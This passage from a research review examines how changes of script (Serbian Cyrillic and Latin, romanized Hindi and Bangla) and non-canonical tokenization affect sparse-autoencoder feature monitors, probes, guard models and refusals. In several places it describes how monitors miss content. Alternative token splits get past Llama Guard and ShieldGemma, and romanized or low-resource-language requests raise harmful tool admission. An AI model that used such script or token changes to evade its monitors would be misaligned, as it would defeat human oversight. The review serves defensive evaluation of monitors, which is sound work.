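Most of the probe studies changed the language along with the script, so they couldn't isolate the script's effect on a model's hidden states. Serbian makes this possible because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. For example, Град градила becomes Grad gradila. The words, grammar and meaning stay the same, but the phrase shrinks from 23 bytes to 12, and the two versions share no tokens that contain letters. Romanized Hindi or Bangla is a less clean test because it has no standard spelling.

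### Sparse autoencoders and labelled features

A hidden state packs information about topic, grammar and language into the same few thousand numbers. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

f = g(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂f + b₂

Each number in f is called a feature. In the version Google released for its Gemma 3 models, the function g sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes active (non-zero) features. Many of the resulting features each respond to one recognizable concept.

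Nobody chooses these concepts in advance. A language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short label for what the feature responds to, such as "diseases and conditions". Neuronpedia, a public directory, publishes such labels.

A labelled feature is attractive as a monitor because it works like an already-trained linear probe. An operator could pick a feature labelled "violent content" and raise an alarm whenever it is active, without collecting any examples. Systems in use instead train a classifier on many features. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, cite one that flagged personal data at the Japanese company Rakuten, and their own topic monitor uses 150 features from each of ten layers. They also describe a dispute over whether features make better inputs than raw hidden states. In their test, classifiers on raw hidden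 states did equally well but had to be several times larger.

### Script, wording, language and meaning

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic from FLORES+, an extended version of FLORES-200. A program produced the Serbian Latin versions. Each sentence also had a paraphrase and an unrelated partner of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the machine-written paraphrases and corrected 29% of the Serbian ones.

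For each text, Karne recorded which features were active at the last token in every layer of Gemma 3 27B. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. If two texts each have 20 active features and share 15, the overlap is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6.

| Texts compared | What changes | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 |
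| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | everything except meaning | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | everything | 0.13 |

An overlap of 0.73 means that about 84% of the features active on the Cyrillic sentence are also active on the Latin one, if both sets are the same size. Switching the alphabet changed the active features less than rewording an English sentence did. The overlap between scripts stayed high through most of the model and dropped sharply near the output.

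The result is less clear for Llama 3.1 8B, which Karne tested with a different autoencoder. The overlap between scripts averaged only 0.48, while the overlap between paraphrases was between 0.4 and 0.6, so changing the script may have mattered about as much as changing the wording.

### Features that miss the same meaning

Even when two sets of features overlap heavily, a particular feature can be active in one script and inactive in the other. This matters for a monitor that relies on a single labelled feature. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels described content rather than, for example, Cyrillic characters. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

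| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian versions is 30.1%, four times the English rate. The selection method exaggerates this ratio, because the test included only features that were active on an English and a Russian version. The Serbian versions have only about twice as many misses as the Russian originals.

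The comparison between the two alphabets is fairer, since neither Serbian version played a part in the selection. At layer 16 there is no clear difference. At layer 53 the features miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The ratio is similar in the last tested layer of Gemma 3 12B, at 1.33. For the 1B model it is 1.18, and the lower bound of the interval is 1.00.

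Choosing a layer by its English results is risky, because layer 53 has the lowest miss rate of the four layers in English but the highest in Serbian Cyrillic.

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some features were active in Serbian Cyrillic but not in Serbian Latin. For example, one labelled "diseases and conditions" was inactive on a sentence about infectious diseases only in Serbian Latin.

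However, some misses occur on sentences that don't contain the concept in the feature's label. Karne inspected 60 missed cases by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had been active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands. In such cases the feature still responds inconsistently to the same content, but a monitor's alarm based on its label would already have been false in English. Karne was the only annotator and could see which script had been missed, so the percentages are rough.

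The test also used ordinary news, travel and educational text, so it doesn't measure how often a feature for violence or deception misses harmful requests. When one feature is inactive, a related one may be active instead, so losing a single feature would have less effect on a monitor that uses many features.

### The earlier Serbian study and the token counts

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study, tested five sizes of Gemma 3 on 30 Serbian sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. The overlap between the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence averaged 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

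| Overlap between | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| A Latin sentence and its Latin paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A Latin sentence and an unrelated Cyrillic one | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In larger models, the features for identical sentences in different scripts overlap more, and those for unrelated sentences overlap less. In the smallest model, changing the script disturbed the features more than rewording did. Rewording clearly had the larger effect only in models with at least 4 billion parameters. Operators often prefer small models for monitoring because they are cheap, so the results for the 27B model may be too optimistic for such monitors.

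The two studies report different gaps in token count between Cyrillic and Latin text, mostly because their sentences differ in length. The smaller study calls the counts "nearly identical", with differences of one or two tokens. In the larger one, a sentence averages 45.0 tokens in Cyrillic, about 14% more than the 39.5 in Latin. The smaller study started from English sentences of 7 to 13 words, while the Serbian sentences in the larger one average about 20 words. At the larger study's rate, a ten-word sentence would need about three more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin. Simpler vocabulary in the smaller study may account for the remaining difference.

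Both studies tested whether overlap was lower when the token counts differed more. The correlation was 0.06 in the smaller study and −0.17 in the larger one, where the difference in token counts accounted for about 3% of the variation in overlap. This evidence supports the conclusion that a few additional tokens make little difference, but not Karne's broader conclusion that tokenization doesn't drive the results. In every sentence pair, changing the script replaces all the tokens that contain letters, so comparing pairs can't measure the effect of that replacement. Serbian Cyrillic also averages only about 2.3 tokens per word on Gemma's tokenizer, whereas many vocabularies split Amharic byte by byte.

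### Units that mark a language and its script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They converted Hindi, Russian, Japanese and other languages into Latin letters and found that two Llama and two Gemma models used largely different units (single neurons or sparse features) for the native and romanized versions.

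They counted only units that are active mainly for one language. For each unit, they measured how often it is active in each language, rescaled those rates to add up to 1, computed the entropy, and classified units with low entropy as language-specific. For example, a unit active on 30% of Hindi tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of three other languages has an entropy of 0.40, while a unit equally active in all four has an entropy of 1.39. The method for sparse features comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025).

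The overlap between the units for native and romanized text was usually below 0.3, and between romanized text and English it was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi changed most of the units. Shuffling a sentence's words had much less effect, so these units seem to depend more on the written form than on grammar.

This doesn't contradict the Serbian results, because the two studies count different things. A feature that responds to diseases in every language has high entropy, so the method discards it, while Karne counts it whenever it is active. A change of script could therefore replace nearly all of a model's language-specific units and still leave most of its content features in place.

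In another experiment, Verma and colleagues took neurons selected for Hindi in Devanagari but not for romanized Hindi, and replaced their values with averages from English text. Llama 3.2 1B then often continued Hindi prompts in fluent English, so these neurons apparently help determine the language and script in which the model writes. The researchers suggest that changes of script might also alter safety behaviour by activating different units, but they did not test this.

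### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

Some models briefly favour Latin letters before they produce a word in another script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) calls this latent romanization. The study used the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to an earlier layer to show which token that layer favours. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, layers 20 to 29 intermittently favoured pieces of *darwaza* in Latin letters before the final layers produced the Devanagari word.

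In Gemma 2 9B, the effect appeared in six of the seven languages measured, with Chinese as the exception. In any given layer, a romanized piece had a probability above 0.1 in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word and about 20% for the last token. Latin letters are therefore only occasionally an intermediate form in these models.

A second experiment is more relevant to monitors because it concerns how a model stores its input. Saji and colleagues took the hidden states of a word from one translation prompt and inserted them into a prompt about a different word. The model then tended to translate the inserted word into Italian, and was almost equally likely to do so whether that word was written in an Indian script or in Latin letters. The model seems to represent meaning in much the same way for both scripts, at least for single common words.

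Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied what determines the script of a model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier could barely distinguish native from romanized text in the early layers but did so almost perfectly in the later ones. The output script depended heavily on a few attention heads, the components that pass information between token positions. For every token, the researchers copied the outputs of five heads from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanized Hindi. The model then answered all 70 test prompts in Devanagari. The reverse change worked for 77% of the prompts. Heads found with Hindi or Arabic also worked in most of the other languages tested, including Russian.

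This may explain why the Serbian versions diverge near the output. A model has to choose a script before it writes, so its late layers may carry more information about script and fewer features that respond to content in either alphabet. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

The evidence is weakest for the scripts that tokenizers fragment most. When a tokenizer splits a letter into bytes, a single byte is hard to interpret with the logit lens, and the work on attention heads used languages with established romanization. Those results may not apply to a language such as Amharic in a model that splits it into bytes.

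### Rare forms and different measures

The Serbian and romanization results might also differ because romanized text is unfamiliar to the models. Karne points out that both Serbian scripts are in real use, while much romanized text is artificial. The miss rates fit this explanation, since they rise as the estimated share of web text falls. Averaged over layers, they are 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic. English makes up 40% to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian 0.2% to 0.27%, with an estimated 70% of Serbian usage in Latin letters.

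By these estimates, however, Serbian Cyrillic makes up less than 0.1% of pages. The models have seen a lot of Russian, so familiarity with the alphabet may help. Serbian Latin has a similar advantage from Croatian, a very closely related language written in the same letters.

Verma and colleagues tried to rule out unfamiliarity by asking models to translate native and romanized text into English. The scores below measure similarity to a reference translation, and higher is better.

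| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Romanized Russian is good evidence that a model can understand a text while using different language-specific units for it. But a model can also understand a written form that is rare in its training data. The other three languages lose much more when romanized, so unfamiliarity remains a plausible contributor for them. The average overlap between native and romanized text also rose from about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, which translates romanized text much better.

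Rarity probably explains part of the disagreement, but the difference in measures seems to explain more. If rare spellings alone broke the connection between scripts, Saji and colleagues would not have found such similar results for words in Indian scripts and in Latin letters. A direct test would apply Karne's overlap measure to romanized Hindi typed by real users and search for language-specific units using the two Serbian scripts, but none of these studies did either.

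### Monitors built on one feature or a few units

A monitor that used one content feature at layer 53 would be unreliable even if the feature's label were accurate. By Karne's figures, a typical feature active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence would miss 26% of the Serbian Latin versions and 35% of the Serbian Cyrillic ones.

The autoencoder's built-in threshold makes this harder to fix. If a change of script pushes a feature even slightly below its threshold, the output is exactly zero, and lowering the monitor's alarm level can't recover the signal. An operator could use the feature's value before the threshold is applied and set a separate alarm level for each script, as with an ordinary probe. This would help only if most of the missed values fall just below the threshold, which Karne didn't measure.

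Combining features reduces misses but adds false alarms. At layer 53, the content features were inactive on 34.6% of the matching Serbian Cyrillic sentences and active on 3.7% of the unrelated ones. A monitor that raises an alarm when any of three such features is active would miss about 4% of the matching sentences and flag about 11% of the unrelated ones if the features' errors were independent. But features are likely to fail together on an unfamiliar script, so the monitor would probably miss more than 4%. A classifier trained on hundreds of features can weigh them against each other, but it can't learn from English examples which features fail in Cyrillic.

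Language-specific units are a poor basis for detecting harm because researchers select them for their response to a language. They might still help an operator choose the right threshold. Code points are enough to identify Cyrillic text, but they can't distinguish romanized Hindi from English because both use the same letters.

Features for harm may also respond partly to language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied eight languages in three models. At each layer, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified each language. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, safety and language features had the most similar directions in the late layers, where the safety signal was strongest. In Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of features stayed largely separate. Suppressing safety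 features could also change the language of the answer.

These results make it hard to choose a layer, because languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but those features predicted harmful answers best in the late layers. English features were the least similar to those of other languages, which is a problem for a developer who looks for harm features in English. The study doesn't isolate script, because each comparison also changes the language. But it is a reason to retest labelled features on each model, especially since Karne tested labels only on the Gemma family.

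A developer can easily run such a test in Serbian by converting harmful and harmless prompts from one alphabet to the other and counting how often a feature changes. Karne also suggests that labelling tools use examples from several languages, or mark features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but has not yet tested either idea.

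## Whether token splitting itself causes the gap

Converting Serbian from one alphabet to the other keeps the words the same but replaces every token that contains letters, so the script and the splitting change together. Researchers can change the splitting alone by giving a model the same characters in different tokens, or by training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers. Most of these experiments measure how well a model answers questions, and a few other studies measure whether it refuses harmful requests, but neither group tests monitors. A guard model is often a retrained language model, so it may react to unusual splits much as the tested models do. Probes and logit-level monitors, however, use the model's activations or logits, which can change even when its answer stays the same.

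### The same text in different tokens

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, which researchers call the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. With the toy vocabulary from the start of this report, "lowest" becomes "low" and "est·", but "lo", "w" and "est·" spell the same word, and so do its single letters. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Models are trained almost entirely on canonical tokenizations, so one would expect them to perform worse on the others.

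Some models still perform surprisingly well when English text is split into smaller tokens than usual. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 English benchmarks, splitting the prompts into smaller tokens either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
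|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Finer splits usually hurt performance more, but they helped on a few tasks, so a larger number of tokens is not harmful in itself. Llama 3.1 identified the purpose of program code 82.9% of the time when the code was split into single characters, compared with 68.6% with the usual tokens.

This tolerance appears when developers train a model to follow instructions. When a prompt was split into single-character tokens, the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, which lack that training, wrote garbled words such as "haviin" and "hoome". Zheng and colleagues concluded that base and instruction-tuned models both understand such prompts but treat them as misspelled, and that the base models then imitate the misspellings. A guard built from a chat model may inherit the tolerance, while an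 encoder without this training may lack it. Text that looks misspelled is probably harder to predict, so splitting could affect a logit-level monitor even when the model answers correctly.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages, with questions on science, mathematics, reading and general knowledge. Compared with the usual tokens, random splits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 23.8%, and single characters lowered it by 41.0%. The corresponding drops were 11.4% and 16.1% for Qwen3 8B, and 9.9% and 20.9% for Gemma 3 12B.

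Part of this loss could come from the longer input. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with alternative splits that used at most 5% more tokens than the canonical ones. These are the shares of correct answers in eight of the languages:

| Language (script) | Usual tokens | Different tokens, similar number |
|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French (Latin) | 80.9% | 81.3% |
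| Chinese (Chinese) | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| Russian (Cyrillic) | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Nepali (Devanagari) | 57.6% | 50.8% |
| Hungarian (Latin) | 78.9% | 71.1% |

This is good evidence that where the text is split can matter even when the number of tokens hardly changes. The text is identical in both columns, so neither the language nor the script can explain the difference within a row. Script also doesn't predict the size of the loss well, since Hungarian loses more than Hindi or Arabic.

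Ghosh and Jyothi also conclude that languages with more tokens per word are more sensitive to new splits. Their analysis of individual science questions only partly supports this. In English, questions with more tokens per word were more likely to fail after a new split (p = 0.021), but the coefficients for Basque and Italian were only about an eighth as large.

These experiments have a more basic limitation. They measure what happens when a model meets *unfamiliar* tokens, whereas a model that splits Amharic into bytes has seen Amharic in bytes throughout its training. Languages that a tokenizer already splits almost into characters make the difference visible. A typical Bengali sentence has only a few thousand valid tokenizations in Qwen3's vocabulary, compared with about 10⁶⁴ in Gemma 3's. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore left Bengali and several other languages out of their main comparison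 and reported them separately:

| Bengali science questions | Usual tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.7% | 53.0% |

Gemma does better than Qwen when each model uses its usual tokens, but worse when the text is split into single characters. Qwen's usual tokens already split Bengali nearly that finely, so it was trained on text in almost the same form. The two models also differ in size and training data, but the result suggests that a model can learn to read small pieces, and that much of the performance drop in these tests comes from unfamiliar splitting.

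In the same study, Ghosh and Jyothi used the final hidden state of each sentence's last token to find the sentence's translation in another language. New splits made this less accurate in all three models, with the largest drop in Thai and smaller drops in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Many probes also use the last token, though usually at an earlier layer, so a new split could shift their scores too. The experiment didn't measure whether harmful and harmless prompts became harder to separate.

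The evidence that training on varied splits helps a model handle new ones is weak. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions, each in up to 30 tokenizations. Averaged over all languages, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. But the relative loss from random splits was 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it, so the model had not become more tolerant of them.

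The one direct result about monitors comes from Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), cited in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026). They found that some alternative tokenizations of English text get past the guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, so token splitting alone can change a guard's decision. But they searched for splits that would cause a failure, which makes their result weak evidence about average performance. People who send ordinary text can't choose its tokens, because the operator's tokenizer splits it. An operator who accepts token sequences directly can restore the usual split by converting them to text and tokenizing it again. The problem could also arise by accident if a developer changes a monitor's tokenizer after training, for example by removing rare entries from its vocabulary.

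### The same training with different tokenizers

Researchers have to retrain a model with different tokens to find out what it loses by *learning* from poor ones. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about one billion parameters on the same mix of English, Chinese, Persian, Italian and Turkish text. The models had the same architecture and starting values, but each used the tokenizer of a different existing model.

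They tested the models on simple questions, such as the capital of France, and on versions altered in ways that native speakers considered realistic. Some versions imitate Turkish typed on an English keyboard, and others write Chinese in Pinyin, its standard romanization. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model lost on the altered versions. The first two columns cover only the four languages other than English. The last covers all alterations, including English ones and technical notation.

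| Tokenizer | Keyboard changes and romanization | Typing errors and other noise | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 | 36% | 23% | 26% |
| Aya | 31% | 25% | 26% |

The choice of tokenizer affects how well a model handles altered text, but the number of tokens doesn't explain the differences. ByT5's tokenizer splits everything into bytes and still does better than most. GPT-2's tokenizer splits far more Chinese characters into bytes than GPT-4o's, but their losses are nearly the same. Altıntaş and colleagues checked vocabulary size, tokens per word and equality between languages, and found that none of them explained the results.

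TokenMonster did best, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and was built from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it tends to give a word the same tokens whether or not the word follows a space or begins with a capital letter. The model using TokenMonster was also less accurate on the unaltered multiple-choice questions, so its accuracy had somewhat less room to fall before reaching the level expected from guessing.

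Existing tokenizers also differ in more than how they split text. Decorative Unicode letters reduced the models' accuracy by 53% on average, but by only 11% for the model with XGLM's tokenizer, because that tokenizer applies NFKC normalization first. To study single design choices, researchers would have to build new tokenizers that differ in one respect at a time, which the team considered beyond its scope.

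The models also saw different amounts of text, because each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is 100 gigabytes for ByT5 and 471 for Gemma 2's tokenizer. To control for this, the team trained four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on the original questions but did not explain the differences in robustness. Model size also made little difference. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at 300 million and one billion parameters and 22% at seven billion.

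These experiments are less informative about ordinary text in a heavily split language. The team kept only questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly, which hides any general disadvantage a tokenizer has in one language. None of the five languages uses an Indic or Ethiopic script, and the models had no safety training.

H and De Nardi (2026), in *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail*, found a much larger effect in scripts their tokenizer was designed for. They compared byte-pair encoding with their own Orthographic Syllable Pair Encoding, which works with written syllables. In the word नेपाली ("Nepali"), these are ने, पा and ली, each a consonant with its vowel sign. They tested both tokenizers on polarity detection in Hindi, Nepali, Urdu and Arabic, using the same architecture, data and training conditions. Byte-pair encoding scored up to 27 macro-F1 points lower,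 with the largest gap in Nepali.

This is the strongest evidence that tokenization can damage a text classifier, such as a guard model. Its implications for guards are limited, though. The classifier was tested on detecting polarity rather than harmful requests, and 27 points is the largest difference, not the average. Training with byte-pair encoding was also unstable, so different training settings might have recovered some of the loss. If the byte-pair tokenizer used GPT-2's rule, which cuts words at their vowel signs, a corrected rule might have recovered more. The English text kept byte-pair encoding throughout, so the finding that English was "largely unaffected" adds little.

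The results of Altıntaş and colleagues are compatible with those of H and De Nardi. A tokenizer that cuts words in unhelpful places may do serious harm, even though the number of pieces by itself predicts little.

### Romanized text with fewer tokens

Romanization changes the script as well as the tokens, so it is a weaker test of whether splitting itself causes the gap. It is still useful because it often lowers the token count, which should narrow the gap if splitting is the cause. But in the *BanglaShield* tests, two guards did much worse on romanized text.

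*5-Dialects-BN* reports both token counts and results for models that translated Bangla dialects into English without being given examples. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Tokens per character, Bangla script | Tokens per character, Latin | BLEU, Bangla script | BLEU, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 31.9 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.37 | 38.4 | 26.4 |
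| Mistral 7B | 1.15 | 0.42 | 16.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.40 | 42.5 | 26.9 |

The number of tokens doesn't explain why romanized Bangla is difficult for these models. Llama uses more than one token per Bangla character, the most of the four models, but translates Bangla script best. When the Bangla is written in Latin letters, Llama needs far fewer tokens, yet its score drops 15.6 points. Gemma's token count hardly changes, and its score drops 10.8 points.

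The study's explanation, that romanization destroys information, rests mainly on the back-conversion test described earlier. On a scale that measures overlap in short runs of characters, Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.1 on the original text, 57.8 on the romanized text and 55.6 on the text converted back. Mistral scored 29.4, 23.2 and 22.5. Restoring the script lowered both models' scores slightly further.

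This may be because the conversion left spelling errors, and a misspelled Bangla word again gives the model unfamiliar tokens. The conversion of Kazakh was far more accurate, and it fixed most of the AI-text detectors' failure.

Another of the study's tests points to unfamiliarity. It compared the usual romanization, called Avro, with two formal schemes, ITRANS and ISO 15919. The formal schemes should lose less information because they mark distinctions that everyday spelling drops, ITRANS with capital and double letters and ISO 15919 with accents and dots. GPT-4o mini scored 50.2 on Bangla script and 43.2 with Avro, but only 28.5 with ITRANS and 30.1 with ISO 15919. Mistral showed the same pattern, while Gemini did about equally well with Avro and ISO 15919. At least the two weaker models, then, handled a common but ambiguous spelling better than precise but rare ones. Token splitting may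 also contribute, because the vocabulary probably has few useful tokens for the rare forms.

In one of the paper's analyses, models fine-tuned on the task had a larger gap between scripts on sentences whose romanized version used relatively many tokens (p ≤ 0.035 for each of four models). This doesn't establish that token splitting causes the gap, because rare and oddly spelled words tend to use more tokens and are also harder to translate.

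The fine-tuned results also look unreliable. All four models lose exactly 12.0 BLEU points in Latin letters, and in a separate classification test with examples in the prompt, all seven models lose exactly 2.0 F1 points. Independent measurements would rarely agree this closely. The claim that romanization "consistently" hurts is also too strong, since five of seven models got higher BLEU scores on romanized text when they reasoned step by step.

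**Harmful requests to models with a web tool.** Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, studied whether a model acts on a harmful request. The model receives the request with a web address and can either decline or call a tool that fetches the page. They call the second choice admission. These are the shares of 296 harmful requests that four models admitted:

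| Model | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin | Chinese, characters | Chinese, Pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 67.2% | 23.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 47.0% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 76.3% | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.9% | 88.5% | 64.2% | 91.5% |
| Average | 43.4% | 69.7% | 43.9% | 74.4% |

The same models accepted 39.1% of the requests in English. Changing the language but keeping its normal script added only four or five percentage points, while changing the script added 26 for Hindi and 30 for Chinese. Script therefore had a large effect on whether the models declined. These results don't cover monitors, which could do better or worse on the same text.

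Both romanizations are unusual. The Hindi version uses ITRANS, which lowered GPT-4o mini's score by three times as many points as Avro did in the Bangla test. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Pinyin is rare in training data, and it gives many different characters the same spelling. Hindi as people normally type it in Latin letters might have a smaller effect. The reported rates cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models also fetched pages more often for harmless romanized requests.

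Nawal and colleagues correlated admission with bytes per character across seven languages to test one possible role of encoding, and found almost no relationship (r = −0.16, p = 0.74). They describe Igbo, at 1.14 bytes per character, as similar to English in fertility. But bytes per character is the same for every tokenizer and predicts token counts poorly, as the comparison of Bengali and Odia showed, so the correlation does not test the effect of token splitting.

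The amount of web text in a language fits the results better. The table shows how much admission rises relative to English, averaged over ten models, with each request in its normal script.

| Language (script) | Web text, billions of tokens | Rise in admission, points |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Chinese) | 39 | 7.0 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 24 | 11.0 |
| Swahili (Latin) | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| Haitian Creole (Latin) | 0.2 | 30.2 |
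| Lao (Lao) | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| Igbo (Latin) | 0.09 | 27.5 |

Haitian Creole and Igbo use Latin letters but have about the same rise as Lao. The four models in the romanization test fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but they admitted 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They were therefore worse at declining harmful requests in Igbo, not just readier to use the tool.

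Translating the requests into English before the model decides whether to admit them gives them ordinary English tokens. For the same four models, admission fell from 73.3% to 50.0% for Igbo and from 55.0% to 42.7% for Swahili. It barely changed for Hindi (43.4% to 42.1%) and Chinese (44.0% to 45.6%). Gaps of 3 to 11 points remain between these translations and the original English requests. Script and the splitting of foreign-language text can't explain them, since all the text is English, so changes in wording are the likely cause. The improvement for Igbo and Swahili is harder to interpret, because translation changes the language, the tokens and the model's familiarity with the text at the same time.

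### Correlations across prompts and languages

When researchers can't change the tokens, they can check whether failures are more common where token counts are higher. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does this for refusals using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the test-takers are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a refusal counts as a correct answer.

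The chance that a model responds safely to a prompt in a given language is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and

- θ is the model's general ability to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English
- γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language
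- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero, so if α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the model responds safely with a probability of σ(2), or 0.88. In another language with a γ of 0.5, the probability falls to 0.82 for a typical prompt and to 0.38 for a prompt that also has a τ of 2.

Zhang and colleagues fitted this model to 1.9 million responses, collected by running 315 harmful prompts in ten languages ten times each on 61 combinations of model and sampling settings. They then divided each prompt's token count by that of its English version and compared the ratio with τ. The correlation was 0.011 (p = 0.55), so prompts that became unusually long in tokens when translated did not become unusually hard to refuse.

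This result does not rule out a tokenization effect that is the same for every prompt in a language. If a tokenizer doubled the length of every Bengali prompt and made them all harder by the same amount, the whole effect would appear in γ, and both τ and the correlation with token length would be zero. The test examines only variation between prompts within a language, and much of that comes from the translator's choice of wording.

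The correlation could also be too low for technical reasons. The researchers counted all tokens with OpenAI's Tiktoken, although four of the five model families come from other companies. Their fitting method also pulls most values of τ toward zero. Some of the largest values reflect bad translation. In Bengali, for example, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall.

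The study does contain good evidence against a simple link between heavy splitting and failure to refuse. Of the 61 combinations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language, including all 16 versions of Grok, xAI's model. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. When the researchers corrected for Bengali requests that Grok had misunderstood, the rate changed by less than a percentage point. More tokens can therefore go together with safer behaviour, at least in a model whose English safety training is weak.

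*PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tested a text classifier for customer support rather than safety. Versions of Laya, an open model that chooses among written options, had to send each of 322 messages in twelve languages to the billing department, the technical department or neither. The correlation between fertility (tokens per word) and accuracy was −0.34 for the version built on an English model and −0.17 for the multilingual one. With twelve languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, so neither result was significant. In the probe study by Balani and Panda, fertility correlated more strongly with the losses, but the correlation was not significant after controlling for resource level.

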